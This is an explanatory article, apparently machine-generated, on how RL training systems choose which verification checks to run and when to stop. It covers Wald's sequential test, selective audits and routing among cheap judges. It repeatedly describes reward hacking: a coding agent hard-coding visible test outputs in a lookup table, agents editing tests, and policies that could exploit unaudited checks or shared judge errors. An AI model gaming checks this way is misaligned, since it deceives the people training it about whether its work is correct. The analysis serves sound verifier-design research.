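# Choosing which verification checks to run: what adaptive routing saves and what it leaves open to reward hacking

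## What is a verification check, and why would a system skip one?

A verification check, often called a verifier in the literature, is an automatic procedure that scores an answer from a language model. It may compare the last line of a mathematics solution with an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or use a second language model to judge the answer. Developers use checks to decide whether to trust an answer and to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes many answers, checks mark each one, and the training algorithm makes the passing answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that this method now underpins most open reasoning models. Part of its appeal is that developers don't have to pay people to mark answers.

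Only the simplest checks take little computing. Better ones can take minutes of computing per answer or a call to a large model, so many systems decide for each answer which checks to run and when to stop.

### One step of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training changes those probabilities.

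Suppose the prompt asks for a function that takes a list of meeting times and returns the smallest number of rooms needed. The policy samples a group of answers, say eight programs. A check gives each program a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then works out how each program did relative to its group, a quantity called the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

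If two of the eight programs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the passing programs and lowers it in the failing ones, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities. Training then continues with the next batch of prompts.

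*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this recipe as group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, and sampled 64 answers per question. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the research institute Ai2, drops the division by the standard deviation because dividing by it gives extra weight to questions where nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. It also discards groups in which all rewards are identical, because their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

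This calculation depends on whether a program passes, not on whether it is correct. Suppose a third program in the group is wrong but passes anyway. The mean rises to 0.375, and all three passing programs now get +1.29. Training therefore reinforces the wrong program as strongly as the two correct ones, and reinforces those two a quarter less than before. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) state formally in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training maximises the probability of acceptance, which stays the same however the accepted answers divide into correct and incorrect.

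### Kinds of check and how they fail

An answer matcher extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, using hand-written rules about what counts as equal. *RLAX* (2025), a paper on a large-scale training system, reports that this takes tens of milliseconds. Matchers tend to err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common matchers on mathematics problems and found that more than 99% of the answers they passed were correct, but that they rejected about 14% of the correct answers. For example, a matcher may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours".

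Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. According to *RLAX*, a good competitive-programming problem needs 10 to 100 tests, each with a time limit of 1 to 10 seconds. Unit tests are more likely to accept a wrong program than to reject a correct one, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't include. Running only a sample of the tests saves time but makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass.

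Proof checkers such as Lean and Dafny confirm that a formal proof, or a program with a formal specification, obeys the rules of logic at every step. The weak point is the translation of the intended task into a formal statement. A valid proof of a badly stated theorem passes, and so does a program that meets a specification too loose to capture the task. Training can also require many calls to a checker. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a single training run with about 200,000 calls to Dafny. The reward rose during that run, but the paper warns against reading the increase as progress on the original tasks, because the reward also gave partial credit to programs that compiled without verifying.

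A judging model is a language model instructed to grade answers. It can assess answers that have no key or tests, but this requires running another model on every answer; the Olmo 3 team hosted a judge with 32 billion parameters for this. Judges lean towards accepting answers, and Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judges approved a response that consisted of a single colon. Weak judges remain common partly because stronger ones cost more to run, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

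These leanings have exceptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a check's errors depends more on what the check compares and who built it than on its family. In one audit they cover, 61.9% of the tests that a language model had written for code repairs were defective and rejected even the reference fix. "Cheap check" and "strong check" are relative terms for the same reason. A strong check takes more resources to run and deserves more trust than the cheap one it is compared with, but it can still be wrong.

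### False accepts, false rejects and reward hacking

A false accept is a wrong answer that passes the check, and a false reject is a correct answer that fails it. Most papers call these false positives and false negatives. If the check falsely rejects one of the two correct programs in the group of eight, only one program passes, and the rejected program gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of +1.73, so training makes that correct program less likely.

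Reward hacking means gaining reward from the checks without doing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats it as a special case of the false accept. In an ordinary false accept, a flawed program passes because the tests don't cover its flaw. In a hack, the model exploits the check or its surroundings, for instance by looking up the published fix on the internet or editing the tests.

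*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clear example of an agent exploiting its tests. The researchers asked coding agents (language models that write, run and revise programs over many steps) to build a compiler for the C language. The agents could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked, while a second set stayed hidden. One agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for each visible test program, stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, and delivered a program that recognises a known input and prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, 7,900 lines long, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run kept the lookup table because it ranked candidates by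 their score on the visible tests. The model's weights never changed during the run, but this selection creates a pressure similar to that of a reward.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can come from an ordinary bug rather than a hack. In another SpecBench task, agents built a database that handled each type of query correctly on its own but failed when a query combined them. One such system scored 100% on visible tests and 35% on hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues include the 65-point difference in their measure of reward hacking, though they grant that the agent did nothing deliberate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough evidence of hacking, and a judging model has to inspect the program before the experimenters count it. The stricter definition seems better, since otherwise every bug that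 slips past a test would count as a hack. The distinction makes no difference to a single training update, because the reward is 1 either way, but it matters for later training. A policy can reuse a lookup table on any problem with visible tests, whereas a bug in handling one query type may never earn a reward again.

### Four ways to arrange the checks

Suppose four checks are available for the meeting-room problem from earlier. The first is a format check, which confirms that the answer contains a program that compiles. The second runs three visible tests, which appear in the prompt as examples. The third runs forty hidden tests, which cover awkward cases such as empty lists and meetings that end exactly when others start. In the fourth, a judging model reads the program and looks for shortcuts. This set-up resembles the one in *Countdown-Code*, which shows the model up to three tests per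 problem and hides the rest. One of the eight programs in the group is a small lookup table that returns the right answers for the three visible examples and zero for everything else.

The simplest approach is to run all four checks on all eight programs and reward a program only if it passes every one. The lookup table fails the hidden tests, so it gets 0. Running every check is wasteful, though, because the system still does forty test runs and calls the judge for a program that does not even compile.

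A second option is to run the same subset of checks on every answer. If the designer keeps the format check and the hidden tests and drops the other two, the lookup table still fails. It would pass every time if the designer kept the visible tests instead of the hidden ones.

A cascade runs the checks in order of how much compute they need and may stop after any of them. A program that does not compile gets 0 immediately, which is called an early reject. A program that compiles moves on to the visible tests and, if it passes those, to the hidden tests. Sending an answer to a stronger check is called escalation. The designer can also allow an early accept, for example by granting the reward to any program that passes the three visible tests. Under that rule, the lookup table earns a 1 without being checked by the hidden tests or the judge.

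Where a cascade stops determines which errors it leaves uncorrected. Huang and colleagues trained a model with a cascade that runs the opposite way from the strict coding example. It accepted every answer that an answer matcher passed and sent only the rejected ones to a judging model. This order suits a check whose passes are nearly always right but whose rejections are often wrong. It would work poorly for three visible tests, because their passes are the results in doubt.

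Finally, a designer can build a learned router by running every check on a set of old answers and training a small model to predict which check is worth running on which answer. In the *RouteAudit* experiments (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the router could use features of the prompt, the results of checks it had already run, and the remaining budget. A router for the meeting-room problem might learn that short programs that pass the visible tests almost always pass the hidden ones, and run no further checks on them.

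The terms "routing" and "cascading" come from work on choosing which language model should answer a query. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) use "routing" for a single choice based on the query and "cascading" for trying a small model first and escalating if its response looks poor, and they note that working systems mix the two. For checks, it is more useful to define a router broadly, as any rule that decides which checks an answer gets, so that a cascade is one kind of router. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) describes the general task in this broader sense, as sending claims to tests, proof checkers, reproduction or judges within a fixed budget.

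### Why skip a check at all

Systems skip checks mainly to save computing time and money. At the limits that *RLAX* gives for programming problems, a batch of 1,000 programs could need from 3 to 280 hours of processor time if every test ran to its limit. Running the tests side by side on a cloud service shortens the wait but doesn't lower the bill. In the *Olmo 3* runs, however, the bottleneck was generating the answers, and the tests ran on a cloud service without holding up training. Skipping saves the most when the check is itself a large model or a long test suite.

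Skipping a check can also improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues observed that small judging models sometimes overthink easy cases and reject answers that a simple matcher correctly accepts, so running the judge on every answer can be less accurate than running it only on those the matcher doesn't accept.

A router's savings should also be measured against the best fixed subset of checks. Hu and colleagues argue that a router that beats running every check may owe its whole advantage to skipping one redundant check, which the designer could have dropped for every answer without any routing.

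### What changes when the answers change

The router's pattern about short programs may be accurate when the designer fits it, but it describes the old policy's answers. If the router is then used in the training loop, a lookup table that is short and passes the visible tests gets a reward of 1 and a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to write lookup tables. Over many steps, the share of short, passing programs that are correct falls, but the router keeps accepting them. The logs don't show this decline because the hidden tests never ran on those answers.

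How often this happens in practice has to be measured, because a policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes stumbles on, and some gaps in checks go unexploited. Still, *The Verification Horizon* concludes from the Qwen Team's experiments with coding agents that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves, and Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates for checks come from a fixed set of answers. The routing experiments in *RouteAudit* also use stored answers, from models that no longer change. A router tuned on past answers fixes which answers receive weak scrutiny, and training then changes the answers. A router that saves a lot on stored answers may therefore still give rewards that stop tracking correctness once the policy has trained on them.

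## When has a system checked enough to accept or reject an answer?

A cascade that can stop early needs a rule for when the results so far are enough. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis faced this problem during the Second World War as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group, as Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. It led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis, the statistics of samples whose size isn't fixed in advance. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a plan for gathering cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions. The investigator decides beforehand what risk of each wrong choice to accept.

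A system can sometimes stop checking early without affecting the verdict. Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, gives the example of an inspector who will reject a batch if a sample contains a set number of defective items. The inspector can stop as soon as that number turns up, because the rest of the sample can't change the verdict. Similarly, a system that requires a program to pass all forty hidden tests can stop at the first failure. Wald's method can also stop when later checks could still change the verdict but probably won't.

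### The running likelihood ratio

Take a check that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The 30% is its blind-spot rate, the share of a model's wrong answers that the check passes. A single pass is weak evidence, so the system runs more checks with the same two rates, for instance tests on fresh random inputs. After each result it updates a likelihood ratio:

ratio = probability of the results so far if the answer is correct ÷ probability of the same results if it is wrong

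The ratio starts at 1. If the check results are independent of one another once we know whether the answer is correct, each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and each fail multiplies it by 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 1/7. A fail moves the ratio further than a pass because correct answers rarely fail.

In the sequential probability ratio test, from Wald's (1945) *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the system accepts the answer when this ratio reaches an upper boundary B, rejects it when the ratio falls to a lower boundary A, and otherwise runs another check.

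The boundaries depend on two error targets: α, the share of wrong answers the system may accept, and β, the share of correct answers it may reject. Consider every sequence of results that ends in acceptance. The ratio at the end of each one is at least B, so each is at least B times as probable for a correct answer as for a wrong one. Adding up all these sequences gives 1 − β ≥ B × α. The same argument for rejection gives β ≤ A × (1 − α). Wald treated both inequalities as equalities and solved for the boundaries:

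B = (1 − β) ÷ α  
A = β ÷ (1 − α)

With both targets at 5%, B is 19 and A is 1/19. The system accepts after three straight passes, which bring the ratio to 27, and rejects after two straight fails, which bring it to 1/49. An answer that fails one of its early checks needs five passes instead of three to be accepted.

Working through every possible sequence of check results gives the test's actual error rates and the number of checks it runs. The table compares this test with the smallest fixed test that meets both targets, which runs seven checks and accepts an answer that passes at least five.

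| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Average checks per wrong answer | Average checks per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run seven checks | 2.9% | 2.6% | 7 | 7 |
| Same rule, stopping once the verdict is settled | 2.9% | 2.6% | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Wald's test | 3.4% | 1.8% | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Wald's test uses a little over half as many checks as the fixed test. Most of that saving comes from stopping once the verdict is settled, which doesn't require a likelihood ratio. Using the ratio saves another half a check on wrong answers and 1.4 checks on correct ones.

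Wald's test accepts 3.4% of wrong answers, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much larger. If the policy gets only one problem in ten right, as it might on hard problems early in training, 24% of the answers the test accepts are wrong.

### How many checks to expect

The average cost can be estimated without listing sequences. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so a pass adds 1.10 to the log of the ratio and a fail subtracts 1.95. For a correct answer the average step is +0.79, and for a wrong answer it is −1.03. A result called Wald's equation, which Coad proves, states that the expected total of the steps equals the average step times the expected number of checks, even though the results themselves determine when checking stops. The total at the end must be close to ln B or ln A. Writing μ₀ and μ₁ for the average step on wrong and correct answers,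 this gives

expected checks, wrong answer ≈ [(1 − α) ln A + α ln B] ÷ μ₀  
expected checks, correct answer ≈ [β ln A + (1 − β) ln B] ÷ μ₁

For the example, the formulas give 2.6 and 3.3, less than the true 3.7 and 4.1. The gap comes from overshoot. The formulas assume the ratio lands exactly on a boundary, but three passes raise it to 27 when 19 would have been enough. Overshoot is too large to ignore when each answer gets only a few coarse checks.

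The expected number of checks also grows quickly as the checks get weaker. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, uses observations that are twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. A check that passes two-thirds of correct answers and one-third of wrong ones gives such observations. A test with a fixed number of these checks needs 23 to bring both error rates down to 5%. A sequential test that stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 32 or 1/32 needs 14 on average.

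Overshoot also affects the error guarantee. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's boundaries guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β. Either rate alone can exceed its target, in this example by up to 0.3 percentage points. Boundaries of 1/α and β guarantee each target separately. For a wrong answer, the ratio starts at 1, its expected value stays at 1, and it is never negative, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Here the safe boundaries are 20 and 1/20, so the extra protection requires almost no extra checking. Fischer and Ramdas also adjust the ratio itself so that it never overshoots. This version keeps both guarantees and needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate boundaries in all their simulations.

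### In what sense the test is optimal

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes call this unexpectedly strong. It means that such a test can't use fewer checks on average for wrong answers, even if it uses more for correct ones. The original proof had some gaps, including a failure to show that one of the procedures it relies on always stops. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, filled them without changing the result.

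The theorem compares the test with others that match its actual error rates, which may be lower than the targets. In the running example, Wald's boundaries give error rates of 3.4% and 1.8%, although the designer asked for 5% for each. Boundaries of 11.5 and 0.062 also meet both targets, with error rates of 4.7% and 3.2%, and save roughly half a check more per answer.

Skibinsky states the theorem for independent observations that all follow the same distribution, which is known beforehand to be one of two specified distributions. Because the theorem concerns the number of observations, it in effect assumes that each one takes the same resources.

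A cascade made of a format check, visible tests, hidden tests and a judge doesn't fit this description, since its checks have different error rates and use very different amounts of resources. The ratio still works for such a cascade because Coad derives the error bounds for any sequence of results whose joint probabilities are known under both hypotheses. A designer can therefore use a different multiplier for each check and even allow for dependence between them. But the optimality result no longer applies. The ratio doesn't show which check to run next, or guarantee that stopping at these boundaries reaches the targets with the fewest resources.

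### Shared errors and shaped answers

The error bounds hold only if the probabilities in the ratio are right. In the running example, a wrong answer passes three times in a row with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose the checks share all their errors, as they would if the system asked the same judging model three times and it made the same mistakes each time. A wrong answer that passes once then passes every time, so 30% of wrong answers pass all three checks. Each check still passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so measuring the checks one at a time would not reveal that they aren't independent. The correct ratio after three passes is still 3, because the later passes add no information, and repeating the check can never raise it to 19. Real checks fall somewhere between full independence and fully shared errors, and only measuring them on the same answers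 can show where.

A different failure occurs if training has shaped a wrong answer to pass each check as often as a correct one does. Such an answer passes three checks in a row with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. The results may still be independent, but the 30% pass rate the designer measured for wrong answers doesn't hold for shaped ones. For shaped answers, a pass should multiply the ratio by 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so it is no evidence either way. If the system keeps checking until it reaches a boundary, it accepts 98% of shaped answers, the same as for correct ones. Running more of these checks doesn't help, so the system needs one that shaped and correct answers pass at different rates.

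A small share of shaped answers is enough to void the guarantee. If they make up a tenth of the wrong answers and the rest behave as before, the overall false-accept rate rises from 3.4% to about 13%. The stored results may not show the problem, because a batch with more shaped answers looks much like a batch with more correct ones. Detecting that the 30% figure is out of date requires a stronger check to establish whether some of the policy's current answers are correct.

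### Two thresholds for a cheap score

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study when a system can rely on a weak check instead of running a strong one. The weak check gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1, and the strong check gives a pass or a fail. For each answer, the system can accept or reject it based on the weak score, or run the strong check and follow its result.

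They first assume that the score is calibrated, which means that among answers with a score of 0.8, the strong check would pass 80%. The designer charges 1 for each strong check and sets two penalties, λ₁ on the false-accept rate and λ₂ on the false-reject rate. At a score of w, the options then cost:

- accept: λ₁ × (1 − w) ÷ the share of all answers that are wrong
- reject: λ₂ × w ÷ the share of all answers that are correct
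- run the strong check: 1

The best policy chooses the option with the lowest expected loss at each score w. Suppose half the answers are correct, λ₁ is 5 and λ₂ is 2.5. The expected loss is 10 × (1 − w) for accepting and 5w for rejecting. Rejecting has the lowest loss for scores under 0.2, accepting has the lowest for scores over 0.9, and the strong check has the lowest in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that two thresholds are always enough, because the loss from accepting falls steadily with the score and the loss from rejecting rises steadily.

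Like Wald's test, the rule has an accept region, a reject region and a region of doubt. An answer in the region of doubt gets a check that determines the final result, whereas Wald's test would run another check of the same kind.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 60% of all answers are correct, a check that gives every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Savings depend on how often the score is close to 0 or 1, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

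Calibration also depends on the set of answers being scored. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that score 0.95, fewer than 95% of answers with that score will be correct, and a fixed threshold of 0.9 will still accept the wrong ones.

### Learning the thresholds while answers arrive

Kiyani and colleagues therefore drop the calibration assumption and adjust both thresholds as answers come in. Their algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, always runs the strong check on answers whose weak-check scores fall between the thresholds. In the accept and reject regions, it follows the weak check's score, except that with a small probability q it runs the strong check anyway. An audit is a strong check run at random like this, regardless of the weak check's result.

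The algorithm moves its thresholds only when it has a strong verdict. The accept threshold is τA, the reject threshold is τR, the step size is η, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

If the strong check fails the answer: τA ← τA + η × (1[w > τA] − α) ÷ q  
If the strong check passes the answer: τR ← τR + η × (β − 1[w < τR]) ÷ q

In the region between the thresholds q is 1, because the strong check always runs there. A further rule stops the thresholds from crossing.

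Suppose α is 5%, the step size is 0.01 and the audit rate is 10%. If an audit finds a wrong answer in the accept region, the accept threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.95 ÷ 0.1 = 0.095, a large jump. Each wrong answer found between the thresholds lowers the accept threshold by 0.0005. Dividing by the audit rate makes each audited answer also count for the nine others like it that nobody checked. On average, each wrong answer moves the threshold by the step size times the share of wrong answers now scoring above it minus α, so the threshold rises when that share is over 5% and falls when it is under.

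Without audits the algorithm could get stuck. If nearly all scores rise above the accept threshold, it accepts nearly everything, sees hardly any strong verdicts, and has no means of noticing that its false-accept rate has gone up. This is the blindness that affects the logs of a fixed router, and random audits are the cure for it. (Whether audit results can also serve as a training signal for the policy is a separate matter.)

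The resulting guarantee makes no assumption about the prompts, the policy or the quality of the cheap score. Choose any number of rounds in advance, and let N be the number of wrong answers among them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-accept rate is at most α plus a slack of

(1 + 2η/q_min) ÷ (ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ (N q_min)) + ln(4/δ) ÷ (3N q_min)

where q_min is the lowest audit rate used. The same bound holds for false rejects, with β as the target and N counting correct answers. The part of the opening term without q_min would remain even if the algorithm saw every strong verdict, because a moving threshold takes time to settle. Everything containing q_min is the price of seeing only some of them.

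The slack can be large. With a 10% audit rate, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the slack after 1,000 wrong answers is 35 percentage points, so a 5% target guarantees only that the error rate is at most 40%. After 100,000 wrong answers, the slack falls to 3 points, but with a 1% audit rate it would still be almost 10. The slack depends mostly on N × q_min, roughly the number of wrong answers that would be audited at the lowest rate. These are worst-case figures, and in the paper's experiments the running error rates settled near their 15% targets.

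### What the strong calls bought

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, where the system had to accept or reject each digit the model proposed. One wrong digit often makes a puzzle unsolvable. Running the strong check on every digit solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.32 strong calls per puzzle, while using only the weak score solved 33.6%. With both error targets at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong calls per puzzle, keeping nine-tenths of the strong check's benefit with 46% fewer calls. Loosening the targets to 10% reduced strong calls to 1.24 per puzzle but lowered the share of puzzles solved to 39.0%.

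The second experiment used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems graded by difficulty. The model wrote complete solutions one at a time until the system accepted one or the budget ran out. On the hardest level, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 calls to the strong check per problem. Always running the strong check reached 63.5% with 2.8 calls. The algorithm therefore made 29% fewer calls but lost 3.5 points of accuracy, a much worse trade than in Sudoku. Kiyani and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak check's score, which is less decisive on hard problems. This is a problem for training, because a policy has the most to learn from hard problems.

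### What an average guarantee allows

The bound holds only on average over all rounds. Kiyani and colleagues attribute this limitation to their choice to base the decision only on the weak verifier's score, not on the prompt or the answer itself. Suppose that 5% of wrong answers are lookup tables, and that the system accepts all of them but catches every other wrong answer. The false-accept rate is then exactly 5%, which meets the target even though the lookup-table exploit always works.

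If training makes the lookup-table exploit a larger share of the wrong answers, audits find more cases of it and the algorithm raises the accept threshold. If all the lookup tables receive the highest possible score, no threshold within the score's range can separate them from correct answers. The algorithm then raises the threshold above that range and sends every answer it would have accepted to the strong check. This brings the error rate back under control but eliminates the savings.

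This correction takes time, and a cumulative average can hide the delay. A system that has accepted 4% of 10,000 wrong answers could accept 125 of the next 500, or 25%, and its overall false-accept rate would rise only to 5%. The policy's next update depends on those recent answers. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) seek a stricter guarantee for models trained with verifiable rewards, a certificate that holds at every round simultaneously, without waiting for a long-run average to settle.

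Kiyani and colleagues allow future prompts and answers to depend on past verdicts in any way, so in principle their guarantee covers a policy in training. The probability in the guarantee comes entirely from the algorithm's own random choices, so the policy must not be able to predict, when it writes an answer, whether that answer will be audited. If it could, it could behave well on the audited answers and exploit the weak check on the rest, and the accept threshold would never rise in response. The experiments hold the language model fixed, so they don't test the guarantee against a learning policy.

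The method also assumes the strong check is always right. Both error rates measure disagreement with it, so a hack that passes it counts as a correct answer. Worse, if the weak check had correctly given that hack a low score, the algorithm would treat the hack as proof that the reject threshold was too high.

### Choosing among several cheap checks

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends this approach to a pool of cheap checks. A single check may work well on easy questions but be overconfident on hard ones. The algorithm picks one check at random for each answer, with probabilities that shift towards the checks that have performed best.

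Each check has its own pair of thresholds, which move by the same update rule. The algorithm compares those thresholds with a score that combines the check's score and an agreement signal, the fraction of the model's other answers to the same question that match this one. A logistic regression weights the two signals, and the algorithm refits it for each check as strong verdicts accumulate.

To choose among checks, the algorithm gives each one a loss:

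loss = λ × (combined score − strong verdict)² + (1 − λ) × cost of the check

The system has each check's cost in advance, but it can measure the squared error only when it picks that check and also runs the strong one. It divides each observed error by the probability of doing both, for the same reason that Kiyani and colleagues divide by q. It then multiplies each check's weight by e^(−learning rate × estimated loss), so it picks checks with high losses less often.

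Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the error rates over the whole pool stay within α and β plus a slack. This slack is an average of the slacks for the individual checks, so spreading the same number of answers over more checks makes it larger. Using two checks equally instead of one increases the slack's main term by a factor of at least 1.4. They also bound the regret, meaning the total loss compared with always using the best single check in hindsight. The expected regret grows in proportion to √T over T rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

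GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidate answers per problem, and two small judging models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters served as the weaker checks. They cost 0.10 and 0.20 per answer, compared with 1.0 for the strong check. Easy and hard problems came in alternating blocks. On MATH, with both error targets at 20%, the routed system reached 73.3% accuracy at an average cost of 0.308, while Kiyani and colleagues' procedure with only the larger judge reached 69.8% at 0.343. The routed system also had the highest accuracy and lowest cost on logic puzzles, trivia questions and algebra.

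The single-judge systems were supposed to hold false accepts to 20%, but on MATH they accepted 77% of wrong answers with the small judge and 58% with the larger one, against 16% for the routed system. The theorem allows this because the stream had only 400 problems and at most 2,000 answers, and at that length the slack can amount to tens of percentage points. The guarantee may therefore provide little protection on a short run. Hajihashemi and Shen report that the judges gave wrong MATH answers an average score of about 0.83, so the raw scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The agreement signal added information that the judges lacked. The paper credits the improvement to routing, score adaptation and selective strong checks together, and it is unclear how much routing contributed by itself.

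The reported cost on MATH is also hard to reconcile with the routing figures. Strong calls account for 0.195 of the 0.308, which leaves 0.113 for the judges. At prices of 0.10 and 0.20, the cheaper judge must have handled about 87% of answers. But the paper reports a 55% probability of choosing the cheaper judge on easy problems and 19% on hard ones. At those rates, the total cost would be between 0.34 and 0.38, which at best matches the cost of using the larger judge alone. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

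For a policy in training, this algorithm needs unpredictable audits and a trustworthy strong check, as the single-check version does, plus enough audits for every check in the pool. On MATH and the trivia questions, the strong check was GPT-4o acting as a judge, so errors it shares with the smaller model that wrote the answers would not be counted. The agreement signal can also become misleading during training, because once a policy settles on one exploit, most of its answers to a question may use it and therefore agree with one another. Refitting can correct for this only to the extent that the exploit shows up in audits.

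The regret bound doesn't guarantee that the router catches reward hacking, because it only compares the router with the best single check on the answers the policy actually wrote. If the policy has learned to fool every low-compute check, even the best of them performs badly, and the router can match it while repeatedly accepting hacked answers. The bound also doesn't account for how a different check would have changed the policy by rewarding different answers.

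### Setting thresholds without any strong check

A strong check isn't always available while a system is running. *CURVE*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a method that needs no labels. It adjusts its acceptance thresholds using estimated risk instead of observed errors, and weights each verifier by its agreement with the others. The paper reports better trade-offs between cost and accuracy than fixed-budget methods on several reasoning benchmarks. It also identifies conditions under which the verifiers' signals carry little information, so further checking is unlikely to help.

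Weighting verifiers by consensus can work as long as agreement between them goes along with correctness, which is plausible when their errors are mostly independent. If they share all their errors, as in the 30% case above, they all pass the same wrong answers, and weighting by consensus could make things worse. Suppose four judges accept a lookup table and a fifth rejects it as a hack. The fifth judge stands to lose weight because it disagrees with the others. A policy trained on the panel's verdicts would then be rewarded for hacks that most of the judges miss, and without labels the system would have no outside evidence that the majority was wrong.

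*JuryProbe* (2026) tests whether a panel of judges is reliable when its members agree, before relying on their consensus. The judges assess factual claims without consulting a reference. The method first runs the panel on a calibration set to estimate how risky its consensus is. If the risk is low, the system follows the panel's majority. If the risk is high, the system checks every claim the panel accepts against evidence and lets the rejections stand. Because this second check can overturn only acceptances, the false-accept rate can't exceed the panel's own.

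*JuryProbe* sets the risk label before deployment and doesn't update it. If the policy later learns to produce a kind of false claim that all the judges accept, a panel that was reliable on the calibration set keeps its low-risk label, and those claims never reach the grounded check. The designer could repeat the calibration at intervals on the policy's latest answers, but each calibration would need trustworthy labels, so the system would again have to run a strong check on a sample of those answers.

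## Which check should run next?

A stopping boundary determines when to stop checking, but not which check to run next. The order of the checks doesn't matter in Wald's test, because all the checks are alike, but in a cascade of tests and judging models it can change the average cost per answer by a third. A designer can sort the checks by cost and rejection rate, pick the one expected to be most informative, or train a second model to find where each answer is most likely to fail.

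### Sorting by cost and rejection rate

Suppose an answer has to pass every check, so one rejection settles the verdict. A set of tests costs 1 unit to run and rejects 40% of wrong answers. A judging model costs 10 and rejects 70% of them. If the two make their errors independently, the average cost of checking a wrong answer is:

- tests first: 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7
- judge first: 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 10.3

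The judge catches more wrong answers, but the tests cost so little that they are worth trying first. In general, the cheapest order runs the checks from the lowest to the highest value of

cost ÷ probability of rejection

This ratio is 2.5 for the tests and 14.3 for the judge. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Mitten, Boothroyd and Kadane independently found the rule in the 1960s.

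The proof compares two neighbouring checks, with costs c₁ and c₂ and rejection probabilities q₁ and q₂. Running check 1 first has an expected cost of c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂, and running check 2 first has an expected cost of c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. The first is smaller exactly when c₁ ÷ q₁ is smaller than c₂ ÷ q₂. Swapping the two doesn't affect the expected cost of any later check, because an answer passes both with the same probability in either order. So swapping any two neighbours that are out of order lowers the total expected cost, and repeating this sorts the whole list from the lowest c ÷ q to the highest.

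The saving shrinks when some answers are correct, because checking a correct answer that passes both checks takes 11 units in either order. With half the answers correct, the average is 9 units with the tests first and 10.65 with the judge first, so running the tests first saves 15% instead of 32%.

*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews versions of the problem with other acceptance rules. If a single pass is enough for acceptance, the best order starts with the check that has the lowest cost ÷ probability of passing and works upward. This fits the cascade that Huang and colleagues trained with, which accepted any answer that either the matcher or the judge passed. If a panel of five judges decides by majority, the best judge to call first is one that is among the three lowest on both cost ÷ probability of passing and cost ÷ probability of failing. There is always at least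 one, since two groups of three drawn from five judges must overlap.

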